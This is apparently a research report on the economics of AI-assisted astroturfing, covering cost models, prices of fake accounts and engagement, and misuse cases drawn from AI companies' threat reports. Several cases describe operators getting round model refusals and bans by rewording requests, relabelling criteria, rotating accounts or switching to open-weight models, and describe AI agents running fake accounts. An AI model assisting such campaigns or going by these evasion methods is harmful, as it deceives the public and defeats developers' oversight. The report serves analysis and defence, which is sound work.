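In the earlier example, a ban once in every thousand drafts raises the cost of a post from 19.6 to 21 cents, too little to matter to an operator. A ban once in every hundred raises it to 33 cents. At that rate, a commenter who has to produce 200 posts a shift and can use half of the drafts would be banned four times a shift and spend about five hours regaining access. At about one ban in 56 drafts, using a model no longer saves money over paying writers.

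Musser's averages follow the same pattern. Detection rates below 0.1% per draft hardly matter, and a rate of 10% removes any reason to use the model. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, the company needs to catch about 4% of them (plausible range 0.9% to 12%). In a plain-language summary for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre behind the paper, Musser concedes that a 10% rate would be extremely hard for a company to achieve.

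All of this assumes that the operator has nowhere else to go. An open-weight model gives the operator an alternative that no company can monitor or withdraw. The operator will therefore put up with monitoring only while

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂,

where p₁ is the usable share of drafts from the monitored model and p₂ the share from the open-weight one. The right-hand side is the cost of a draft multiplied by the monitored model's lead in quality. Suppose the monitored model has 50% usable drafts and the open-weight one 45%. A post costs 21.8 cents with the open-weight model and 19.6 cents with the other, so monitoring can never cost the operator more than about 2.2 cents a post. A ban once in every 630 drafts or so is enough to make the operator switch, and catching more abuse after that costs them nothing.

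Over ten million posts, 2.2 cents comes to about $220,000. Musser similarly finds that monitoring can add less than $250,000 in costs if more than half of each model's drafts are usable and the open-weight model does 90% as well as the other. Elsewhere the paper gives $740,000 for a narrower gap, with 75% of one model's drafts usable and 70% of the other's. But with average parameter values, the paper's own formula gives about $96,000 for that gap. Even the most expensive combination of wages and reviewing speeds gives less than $1 million, well below the $3 million at the top of Musser's range. The lower figures therefore look more reliable.

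Developers can also train a model to refuse requests for propaganda, which lowers p and can cost an operator more than bans do. If refusals cut the usable share in the example from 50% to 25%, a post costs 39 cents and the saving shrinks to 11%. An operator can limit this cost too by using an open-weight model that complies. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written, don't appear in the formula because they make a post easier to recognise without changing its price.

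### Open-weight models since 2023

When Musser wrote, capable open-weight models existed, but the best models were private. The CSET summary therefore predicted that propagandists would start with services like ChatGPT and switch to open-weight models if monitoring cut them off about once in every hundred drafts. The gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the strongest models by a year or less on several measures. A model a year behind the best is far ahead of anything Musser could have priced in 2023, and comments of two or three sentences are easy to write, so the difference between p₁ and p₂ must now be small for this task. If the two were 97% and 95%, monitoring could cost the operator in the example about $21,000 over ten million posts.

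Running such a model takes little equipment. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND Corporation researcher Puri (2026) collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed to reproduce past campaigns with models of up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One campaign used a botnet of 13,000 accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum over two weeks. The simulations allowed for up to 100,000 posts of up to 100 tokens each, which a model could finish in 15 days by generating fewer than eight tokens a second.

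A single high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of the estimated range. Ten NVIDIA data-centre chips of a type introduced in 2017 would cover the upper estimate for every campaign in the study, including the voice-cloning and fake-image schemes. Puri says ten of these chips cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay. Puri had already multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for steps the simulation might have missed. Puri also says the simulation could not show whether models this small write well enough. For that, the paper relies on other researchers' experiments. In one of them, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive as many larger ones.

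At Musser's average cost, human writers would have charged about $29,000 for those 65,000 tweets. GPT-6 Luna would charge less than $5.

Bans matter relatively more to an operation without reviewers. At one ban in a thousand drafts, they add about 0.7 cents to the cost of each, a hundred times what it costs to generate the post with GPT-6 Luna. The operator still pays far less than 44 cents, so monitoring won't bring back human writers, but it does give the operator a strong reason to switch to an open-weight model. Puri argues that reports of OpenAI closing malicious accounts make offline models more attractive for the same reason.

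Musser also asked whether a government should train a propaganda model of its own. If it could adapt an existing open-weight model for $600 and get 85% usable drafts, or train one from scratch for $4.6 million (an estimate of what GPT-3 cost) and get 100%, training would pay off only after about 410 million posts. The biggest state campaigns in the data that Twitter released for 2018 to 2021, those of Serbia and Saudi Arabia, had about 17 million tweets each by Musser's estimate. China's hidden commenters may post hundreds of millions of comments a year, but they are scattered across many offices, none of which would recover the cost alone. A government that trained its own model would also risk someone releasing a better free one in the meantime. Developers have released many since 2023, which further weakens the case for training.

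### Where the estimate is weakest

The wage figures come from a few job advertisements and news reports about Russia. When the model is nearly free, errors in these figures change the dollar amounts saved but not the percentage, which depends only on α and p. Wages mattered more in 2023. At the very bottom of Musser's range, with posts at 6 cents and drafts at 2.4 cents, the operator in the example would have spent more with a model than without one. At current prices, the operator would save money even with posts at 6 cents.

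The assumption that reviewers earn the same as writers is more doubtful. An operator might need better-paid people to judge whether a draft sounds like a retired nurse from Ohio. If reviewers cost twice as much as writers, the 60% saving in the free-model example drops to 20%. But it may be more likely that reviewers earn less than writers. The IRA paid its American department about double, and an operator doing the same would save 80% if a model supplied the English and ordinary staff could check the drafts. Neither Puri nor Huang and colleagues measured α, p or reviewers' pay, so the 2023 estimates of the human side have not been improved.

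The model treats α and p as separate, although a reviewer can trade one for the other, since more careful editing makes more drafts usable but takes longer. Musser's main results also assume that starting to use a model costs nothing. That is roughly true for a troll farm that already has staff and accounts, and the $600 for adapting an open-weight model changes the results little. If the operator is banned once in every thousand drafts, a monitored model is cheaper only up to about 130,000 posts, after which the savings from using the open-weight model exceed the $600.

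Musser's figures apply to posts of about 40 tokens. Longer pieces, such as the 700-character blog posts that the IRA required, take people more time to write, but a model's drafts of them may also need more correction, so the saving could be larger or smaller. Huang and colleagues showed that generating long texts costs almost nothing, but they did not measure how much editing an operator would want to do.

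Copied text is the biggest problem for the comparison. Troll farms often posted the same message from many accounts, and Musser's 44 cents covers pasted and original comments alike. If a writer produces one message for 44 cents and posts it from a hundred accounts, each copy costs 0.44 cents, about a fortieth of the 17.6 cents for a reviewed draft from a free model. An operator satisfied with copies would therefore pay much more for reviewed drafts, though each message would be different. Unreviewed drafts cost 0.007 cents each, so they are cheaper than copies and also original. Musser acknowledges that the estimates leave out this gain in quality. Some state campaigns in Twitter's data already relied heavily on automation. Accounts linked to Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for instance, automatically posted verses from the Quran, and a language model would have improved their posts without saving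 them much.

Operators may also ignore possible savings. Musser points out that a government office whose budget depends on its headcount has little reason to cut writers, while a private firm working for a fee can keep what it saves. Many operators may choose whatever is easiest to use, even if it costs more, which would make bans more of a deterrent than the formula suggests. At the IRA, the wages of ordinary writers probably made up less than half of all spending, so a 70% cut in writing costs would have lowered total spending by less than 35%.

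## What stays expensive when writing is nearly free?

An operation that fakes a crowd pays for five things: writing, accounts, connections that hide where its computers are, distribution (getting posts in front of people) and management. If writing takes a share s of the budget, and a language model cuts the cost of writing by a fraction r, then

total saving = s × r.

An operation that spends 30% of its budget on writing and cuts that cost by 70% saves 21% overall. If writing were free, the operation would save 30%, the most any model could save it.

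The operator may prefer to keep the same budget and post more. Suppose an operation spends $30,000 a month on writing and $70,000 on everything else. If every extra post needs its share of accounts, connections and supervision, a 70% saving on writing lets the operator post 27% more. If the existing accounts and managers could handle any number of posts, the $30,000 would buy 3.3 times as many. Real operations presumably fall between the two, depending on how fast the other four costs grow with the number of posts.

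### What one Russian network paid for

The fullest recent budget comes from a Russian network that its staff call the Company. Associates of Yevgeny Prigozhin ran it until his death in 2023, when Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service took over. An anonymous source sent 76 of its internal documents to The Continent, an African news outlet. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026), an investigation for a consortium of journalists, puts the budget at nearly $7.3 million for January to October 2024, or about $750,000 a month. Paying to publish articles often took more than $300,000 a month, at least 40% of that average. Spending was uneven, so the share was probably smaller in some months. In July 2024, the network received more than 90 million rubles in cash, about $1 million.

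According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026), the Company placed 516 articles for $340,000 in August 2024, or about $660 each. Peruchon and Layan describe the same statement as also covering videos and social media posts, so an article may have cost a little less. Writing one cost far less. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist who worked for Russian propagandists in the Central African Republic, earned $50 per article. At that rate, writing 516 articles would cost about $26,000, or 3.4% of a month's budget. This estimate is rough because Yalike's fee comes from another time and possibly a different arrangement. But even if the true figure were three times as high, free writing would save the Company only about a tenth of its budget.

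The rest of the $660 bought a newspaper's name and its readers. Euromaidan Press' *Russia listed Ivory Coast as a promising country for influence operations* (2026) reports rates of $250 to $700 per article for nearly 650 articles in 35 French-language outlets in West Africa. In Argentina, the consortium Forbidden Stories found about 250 placements for around $280,000, or about $1,120 each, and one article about Libya cost $10,000. In South Africa, nearly a dozen influencers received an average of $150 for every post on X against the Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party, according to account tables that Forbidden Stories examined. One of them confirmed the rate but denied working for Russian agents.

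The Company also paid for telephone polls, graffiti artists and demonstrators, whom its budget sheets list under "picket events". It had 98 operatives by May 2024, some of whom were jailed in Chad and Angola. A language model could draft the slogans for a paid demonstration, but the organiser would still have to pay the people who attend.

Rybar, a Russian network best known for its Telegram channel, planned a similar mix. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including X and Telegram accounts, an investigative website about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for an election interference team that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious of these African projects was budgeted at up to an estimated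 $600,000 a year. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, that would buy more than eight billion short posts, so a client would be paying almost entirely for other things. The figure is an asking price, and OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the pitch.

### The price of an account

The Company bought ready-made profiles for some of its fake citizens. In August 2024, the head of its media department sent a seller a list of names over Telegram, including Aminata Djerma and Oumar Koudou, and asked for matching Facebook profiles.

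Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they let a new user in. Sellers with thousands of physical or virtual SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want accounts in bulk. To study this market, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the index's *Methodology*, they identified 17 vendors and chose several of the ten with the most web traffic, mainly those that make both price and stock freely available. A script collects the figures, and the index averages the asking prices, giving more weight to vendors that claim to have more stock.

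In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $0.08 with a Russian phone number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.26 with an American one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It cost $3.24 with an Australian number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. By platform, the global average was $0.08 to $0.11 for Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and LinkedIn, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

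The researchers compared prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see the country code of an account's phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number, while on Facebook an account from any country will work. The researchers suspect that influence operations drove the increases, though they can't tell from prices alone who was buying. The increase adds about 15 cents to the price of each account.

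When the researchers tried to register American Facebook accounts, verification succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor's numbers and more than 90% of the time with another's. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them. Physical SIMs from ordinary carriers look like any other customer's, but supplying them in bulk takes large banks of phones.

Finished accounts are also cheap. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence regularly tests platforms by buying fake engagement. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), which reports its latest round, found Instagram and X accounts for about one euro cent and accounts on the Russian network VKontakte for about 72 cents. The cheapest accounts cost less than the index's average price for a single verification, presumably because sellers register them in bulk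 with the cheapest phone numbers. Accounts ready to run advertisements cost more, especially on YouTube.

Accounts also have to last. Five weeks after buying engagement, the researchers checked the 30,011 accounts that had delivered it. Platforms had removed 50.4% of them on average, compared with about 13% in 2024. An operator who needs lasting accounts can divide the price by the share that survive:

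| Platform | Average price of a verification | Accounts gone after five weeks | Price per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | 22% | $0.13 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | 4% | $0.11 |
| X | $0.10 | 82% | $0.56 |

The last column combines the Cambridge prices with the NATO centre's removal rates, which come from accounts that sell likes and comments to anyone. A carefully run persona may survive longer, but it costs more to prepare. Operators often warm up a new account by having it behave like an ordinary one before they put it to use. The price of a verification doesn't include the time and upkeep this takes.

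The index also leaves out the cost of hiding an account's location. Some verification vendors also route customers' traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin. When a registration fails, some platforms block the internet address too, so the operator loses the connection along with the account. The IRA's accountant listed proxy servers separately, and a model that writes better comments doesn't make them cheaper.

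### Buying an audience

Operators can buy likes, views and comments to make their accounts look popular. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts and bought engagement for them from ten providers. They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. Their report gives the cost as €252, but gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, and the payments to the ten providers came to about $230. Either way, each comment, like, share or view cost roughly a quarter of a cent on average. On X, €10 would have bought 156,000 views.

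Platforms are getting better at making this trade harder. Providers delivered about 76.5% of the order within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024. Four weeks after the purchase, 43% of the fake engagement was still visible on X, 56% on YouTube, 84% on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky.

Views from fake accounts don't put a post in front of real people, but advertising does, and the researchers found that it was cheap too. They spent €130 on advertisements from purchased accounts and got 206,234 views and 200 likes, or 63 euro cents per thousand views and 65 cents per like. The advertisements were not political, and political ones might face stricter checks. Even so, these prices are tiny beside the $660 the Company paid for an article. An advertisement carries a label and few people respond to it, while a newspaper article has the paper's reputation behind it.

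A language model may help an operator avoid paying for distribution. In an analysis for the NATO centre's study, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found that newer fake accounts post less on their own pages and more under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians, who already have audiences. A comment there has to fit the conversation, and a model can write thousands that do. In the discussion of Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic. The number of people who noticed or believed the comments from those inauthentic profiles is unknown.

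Engagement sellers seem to be small businesses. Latvia's financial intelligence unit helped the researchers trace the sellers' cryptocurrency payments and found that one Russian provider's wallet had received about $265,000 over 26 months, or $10,200 a month. The wallet of a provider the researchers labelled British had received about $124,000 over 28 months. Both providers probably used other wallets, so these figures are minimums.

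### A thousand accounts aimed at Malaysia

Some firms now sell the whole chain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a commercial election platform that a user built with the company's model, Claude. Anthropic banned the user and linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform was disguised as a tool for countering disinformation, but its own documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

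The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts, mainly to reach people in Malaysia. Its software warmed up each account and regularly changed the technical details by which X might recognise it. The operator could track likes and views on dashboards and set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account, to support him. At the price the NATO centre's researchers found, a million views on X would cost about €64. The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for another senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them because they came from the operator's own tools.

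The operator also loaded census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Claude also rewrote real news for a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse, which published the articles under invented bylines, and worked on dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude refused some of this work, the operator negotiated milder wording.

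Much of the effort Anthropic describes went into running and disguising accounts, which suggests that the operator saw this as harder than producing text. But Anthropic could see only what this user did with Claude, including its programming tool, so its description may overstate the role of software and miss text generated with other models. Anthropic found no evidence that the content had spread into genuine communities. It placed the operation in category two of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts.

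Because models also write software, they can lower costs other than writing. Without a model, building those dashboards would have required programmers. The total saving is therefore the sum, across all parts of the budget, of each part's share times the saving on it. Suppose an operation saves 70% on writing, which is 30% of its budget, and 50% on software and management, which are another 20%. It saves 21% plus 10%, or 31% in total. In a test by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, routine publishing needed no human intervention after the initial set-up. They kept prompts in a spreadsheet, had models produce the text, images and videos, and used a commercial scheduling service to post the results on every platform in the test.

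According to Anthropic, the operator also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, apparently without success. *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (The Star, 2026) reported on 18 November that the regulator had asked Anthropic for more information. Five days later it was still waiting for a reply, according to *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026).

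### Can defenders raise the price?

If an account costs A and lasts for N posts, it adds A/N to the cost of each post. A 10-cent account that lasts for 300 posts adds 0.03 cents. That is nearly five times the cost of generating a short post with GPT-6 Luna, but it is still almost nothing. Defenders can raise A by making accounts harder to get, or lower N by removing them sooner. Even at the Japanese price of $4.93, a platform would have to remove each account after about 11 posts for accounts alone to cost 44 cents per post, which is Musser's estimate for human writers. Higher prices therefore work best together with fast removal.

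Phone and identity checks have the best evidence behind them. University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. A Japanese verification costs 19 times as much as an American one. Countries differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence of what happens when one country changes its rules. Britain's law against SIM farms, passed in April 2025 and the first in Europe, may provide a better test. Russia's ban on registering accounts for third parties led vendors to suspend Russian verifications by September 2025, but they kept selling numbers from other countries. An operator can buy a foreign number to use on Facebook or X, so national rules probably protect messaging apps better.

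The objection is that a phone number tied to an identity card lets a government find out who wrote a post. VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's test, more than any other platform. The researchers could not test its advertising system because it requires a government-run identity check, and few Russian dissidents would want to post under those conditions. Even there, the bots the researchers identified had been reposting pro-Kremlin material.

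Proof of personhood is meant to avoid this problem. Each user holds a credential showing that the account belongs to a real person with no other account on the platform, ideally without revealing who the person is. A thousand fake supporters would then require a thousand people. The obvious weakness is that people could rent out their credentials. If each charged $5 a month, an invented figure, the operator would pay $5,000 a month instead of about $100 once for verifications on X. The Company already paid real influencers to post, and the cyborg propaganda apps that Kunst and colleagues describe publish through supporters' own verified accounts. Renting does bring back an old risk for the operator, since any of the thousand people could talk to a reporter. There is little evidence on how well proof of personhood would work against astroturfing. It also gives power to whoever issues the credentials,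 and could shut people out of online discussion if they lack documents or have reason to fear the issuer.

Labels that show an account's country are less intrusive, and X introduced them in late 2025. The Cambridge researchers favour them but note that many vendors sell ways around them. The labels do catch careless operators. OpenAI describes a campaign whose Facebook Pages posed as news outlets in African countries, while Facebook's transparency settings showed that some of the administrators were in Russia and Ukraine. One Page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought it from an unrelated supplier. Any reader could look this up, but Meta still had to take the Pages down. A wrong label can also hurt genuine users. An exile who hides her location for safety may look like a foreigner posing as a local, and an accurate label may tell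 her government where she is.

Limits on paid reach would raise the cost of distribution. In the NATO centre's test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could buy accounts ready to advertise on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, so checks on advertisers' identities evidently have gaps. Of the fake comments they ordered on advertisements, TikTok let none through and Facebook fewer than 1%, but Instagram ended up with more than three times the number they had paid for. *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, an Integrity Institute study for the British regulator Ofcom, draws on interviews with people who work on platform safety. It suggests that account verification can greatly reduce unauthorised access but adds friction for legitimate users. The study concerns fraud, so its lessons apply to astroturfing mainly where operators use hijacked accounts. Limits on platforms would not have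 affected the Company's largest known expense, its direct payments to newspapers and journalists.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to reduce the risk of manipulation. The rise in account removals from 13% to 50% is weak evidence that the law is working, because X removed 82% of the fake accounts and TikTok 4% under the same duties, and the highest rate was on VKontakte, a Russian platform. X has published no new enforcement report for the period. TikTok was the only company to discuss the findings with the researchers, and it removed fake engagement only from the posts they sent it.

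Stricter duties could also encourage platforms to delete too much. Platforms removed less than a quarter of the fake accounts that the researchers reported, which looks like negligence. But a Chinese operation that OpenAI linked to law enforcement filed abusive reports against dissidents' accounts, and a platform that acted on every report would have removed those accounts.

Governments can also go after the sellers' money. Most of the payments to the providers passed through cryptocurrency services that pool many customers' funds, and the Latvian investigators could reliably trace only four of the ten payments. One of the four went to the Russian provider, which appeared to use an account at Binance, a large exchange. EU sanctions forbid crypto companies from serving people and firms in Russia, so Binance may be violating them if the Binance company involved falls under EU law and the provider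 is Russian.

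## How many people does an operation that uses AI still need?

In 2014 the Internet Research Agency expected each employee on its English-language project to run 16 accounts. At that rate, a thousand accounts would need about 63 people, plus managers to check their work. Operators who use language models have staffs of anywhere from one person to several hundred, and a few have handed whole networks of accounts to AI agents.

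All the evidence comes from operations that somebody caught. OpenAI and Anthropic can read what a customer typed into their models, but they can't tell how many people work with that customer, and they can't see operators who run open-weight models on their own computers. Meta sees the accounts and has to infer who or what controls them. A user who seems to work alone may therefore have colleagues. One careful person with a downloaded model would be the hardest to catch, so such operations are probably under-represented.

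### Hundreds of staff with AI added

The largest workforce appears in the February 2026 report in which OpenAI described Rybar's price list. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. According to one of these status reports, 300 operators worked in the user's province, and according to others, there were equivalent teams elsewhere. The user claimed that the teams had thousands of social media accounts and had posted millions of times on Chinese platforms and tens of thousands of times on foreign ones.

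They used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, write posts and do internal paperwork, mostly running open-weight models on their own machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images.

Much of the remaining work was beyond any language model. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures online as authentic. Operators also posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. If all 300 operators in the province had shared the work, each would have written about 170 posts, less than the quota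 for a single shift at Cyber Front Z. The unit may have been smaller, and its staff also posted on Chinese platforms, but writing for foreign audiences can't have filled most of their time.

A large organisation can also carry on when a model refuses to help. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

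The staffing figures come from one official's own reports, so they may be inflated. OpenAI could match some of the claims to traces online. For instance, the user described a campaign that spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such posts in 2023. Those matches confirm that the campaigns took place, but not how many people worked on them.

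In Iran, models seem to have taken over planning while people still did the posting. In the September 2026 report that exposed the Malaysian platform, Anthropic describes three users who worked for or with state propaganda institutions. They had Claude write operating manuals, design personas and draw up schedules for amplifying posts, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. One of the operations also ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, in which dozens of activists across several provinces repackaged the security services' announcements under personas with no visible link to the services.

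A model can also help supervise staff. Another user, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, produced daily content for a local radio station. The user had Claude write a marking scheme for articles, a three-strike dismissal procedure, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user then scored the staff's articles against the scheme and asked Claude whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scheme rewarded political loyalty, the user kept those criteria but gave them neutral names.

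A model can read everything a worker writes, so an organiser can monitor a large staff with fewer managers than Cyber Front Z needed.

### Editors with a model at the desk

Four other users whom Anthropic banned produced material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor took material from Telegram channels and had Claude write it up in Latin American Spanish, while a Sputnik presenter and producer oversaw the work. An employee of a state-owned outlet made captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television, and at least one of them went on air.

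Most of this was propaganda under a known name, so it wasn't astroturfing. But the contractor also supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel, and the Moldovan editor's stories passed through several outlets so that they seemed independently confirmed.

These people worked much like the reviewers in Musser's cost model, except that they also supplied the facts and the slant. They chose the stories, and one user told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified. Anthropic says each person could produce what would normally take a team of trained editors, but it didn't time anyone and couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

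### One person and a script

A single operator in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, had much less help. This person invented news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, which lost power in the July 2024 uprising, and attacked its rivals. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and bans.

A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or at least 100 batches. The output went through a series of cloud folders, other software turned it into sound and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube weeks ahead. The operator wrote or adapted the scripts, chose emotionally charged topics, and kept the accounts going. A person writing two such stories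 a day by hand would need five months to write 300, before making any videos.

Anthropic found no proof that the party paid for or directed the work. The operation published fake news for rural viewers and didn't pose as a crowd of ordinary people, but the same set-up could write comments just as easily.

A Kenyan marketer asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 general election. The marketer used the same method for retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

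The user came to Claude with the political messages already decided, and often pasted in draft tweets for the model to make sound more human. In several sessions Claude also built a small tool with a button for copying all 50 posts, which suggests that somebody still pasted them in by hand. At the Cyber Front Z rate of 20 to 25 comments an hour, a person could write 50 tweets in about two hours, so the model saved this user an afternoon per batch at most. Anthropic found that the posts stayed within a group of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

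Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation that one person may have run almost alone. Meta's investigators traced 72 Facebook accounts, 16 Instagram accounts and a set of fake local news sites to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, though the report doesn't say that the expatriate worked alone. The sites supported Ukraine's military and addressed readers in ten countries. The operation used language models to write ordinary news articles to surround the political content, and published them under the names of invented journalists. Before language models, the operator would have needed writers or translators for most of the languages. The Instagram accounts had only about 500 followers in total.

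A single user can also be part of a much larger operation. Anthropic banned one who managed about 300 fake influencer accounts as part of a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The user's standing instructions for the model named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic linked the campaign to the country's government with high confidence.

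### An AI agent with a committee above it

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, kept its editors and gave them a shared AI agent called "Viktor", which ran on Claude. At least four of the people involved worked for official media of the MEK's political front. Each user's workspace had memory files with banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. Because these files persisted, the agent could keep producing material without someone directing each session, and newcomers could reuse rules that others had worked out.

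The agent wrote Persian-language posts for automated networks of Instagram accounts, whose first posts avoided naming the Mojahedin. One user also had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that man, and used it to discuss politics with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that software was helping to write the messages. Live conversation like this used to occupy one person for as long as it lasted.

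Even so, people stayed in charge. Editors corrected the material and passed it to managers, and a committee approved it. The group presumably did this because a mistake in the voice of a real activist could expose the scheme. Anthropic suspects the operation was centrally directed but couldn't verify to what extent.

### AI agents that run the accounts

An earlier commercial network, which Anthropic described in 2025, used Claude for more of the work. Its operator sold political campaigns to several clients and ran more than 100 personas. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each account should comment on, like or repost real users' posts. People still set the clients' political line and designed the personas.

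Meta's 2026 report describes a larger version from Israel. Operators there set up Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in eight countries, including France, Togo and Angola. Clusters of automated accounts, connected to a commercial AI service, wrote relevant comments under the main accounts' posts to make them look popular. The operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta removed 1,259 accounts and judged that the network was working for several clients. At the Internet Research Agency's ratio, that many accounts would have needed 79 employees. In the Israeli network, people apparently managed only the few accounts that needed a convincing identity, and software ran the rest.

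GoLaxy, a Chinese company, may have built something more ambitious. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) reports that internal documents leaked to researchers suggest the company was using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Two of the researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University, discuss the documents with DiResta in *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the national-security site Lawfare. According to Lawfare, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates personas.

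One of its targets was the Hong Kong protests of 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so the early work probably depended on people and older software. The papers are also a company's description of its own product, so their claims may be as doubtful as the Social Design Agency's.

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that state-backed and private groups had let AI agents run campaigns from start to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the investigation. American intelligence agencies and outside security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in Iran and China and to two private Israeli firms. The groups downloaded Chinese open-weight models and used them to build hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political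 posts and coordinated their messages. Most of the description comes from unnamed US officials, but Meta and one of the firms have confirmed parts of it.

Meta's evidence for the Iranian campaign is the most detailed. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which also draws on the Times, says the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, attacked Republicans and had nearly 80,000 followers. These are almost certainly the four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers, that Meta had removed by August. Meta confirms that the operators were in Iran, but it describes people who ran personas and used AI for some of the content, and it doesn't mention AI agents. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) also reports that operators used AI to make some of the posts, including memes.

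The officials may know more than Meta, which can't see what software runs on a computer in Iran. Either way, 35 accounts would have kept only two or three Internet Research Agency employees busy, so the agents can't have replaced many people.

The biggest figure comes from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given AI agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents, which ran on a DeepSeek model, published material for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election and commented on posts to boost engagement. Sellek said they weren't very successful. He called the project defensive research into how people might misuse poorly protected models, and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He admitted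 the company should have told the platforms. Meta says it removed most of the accounts.

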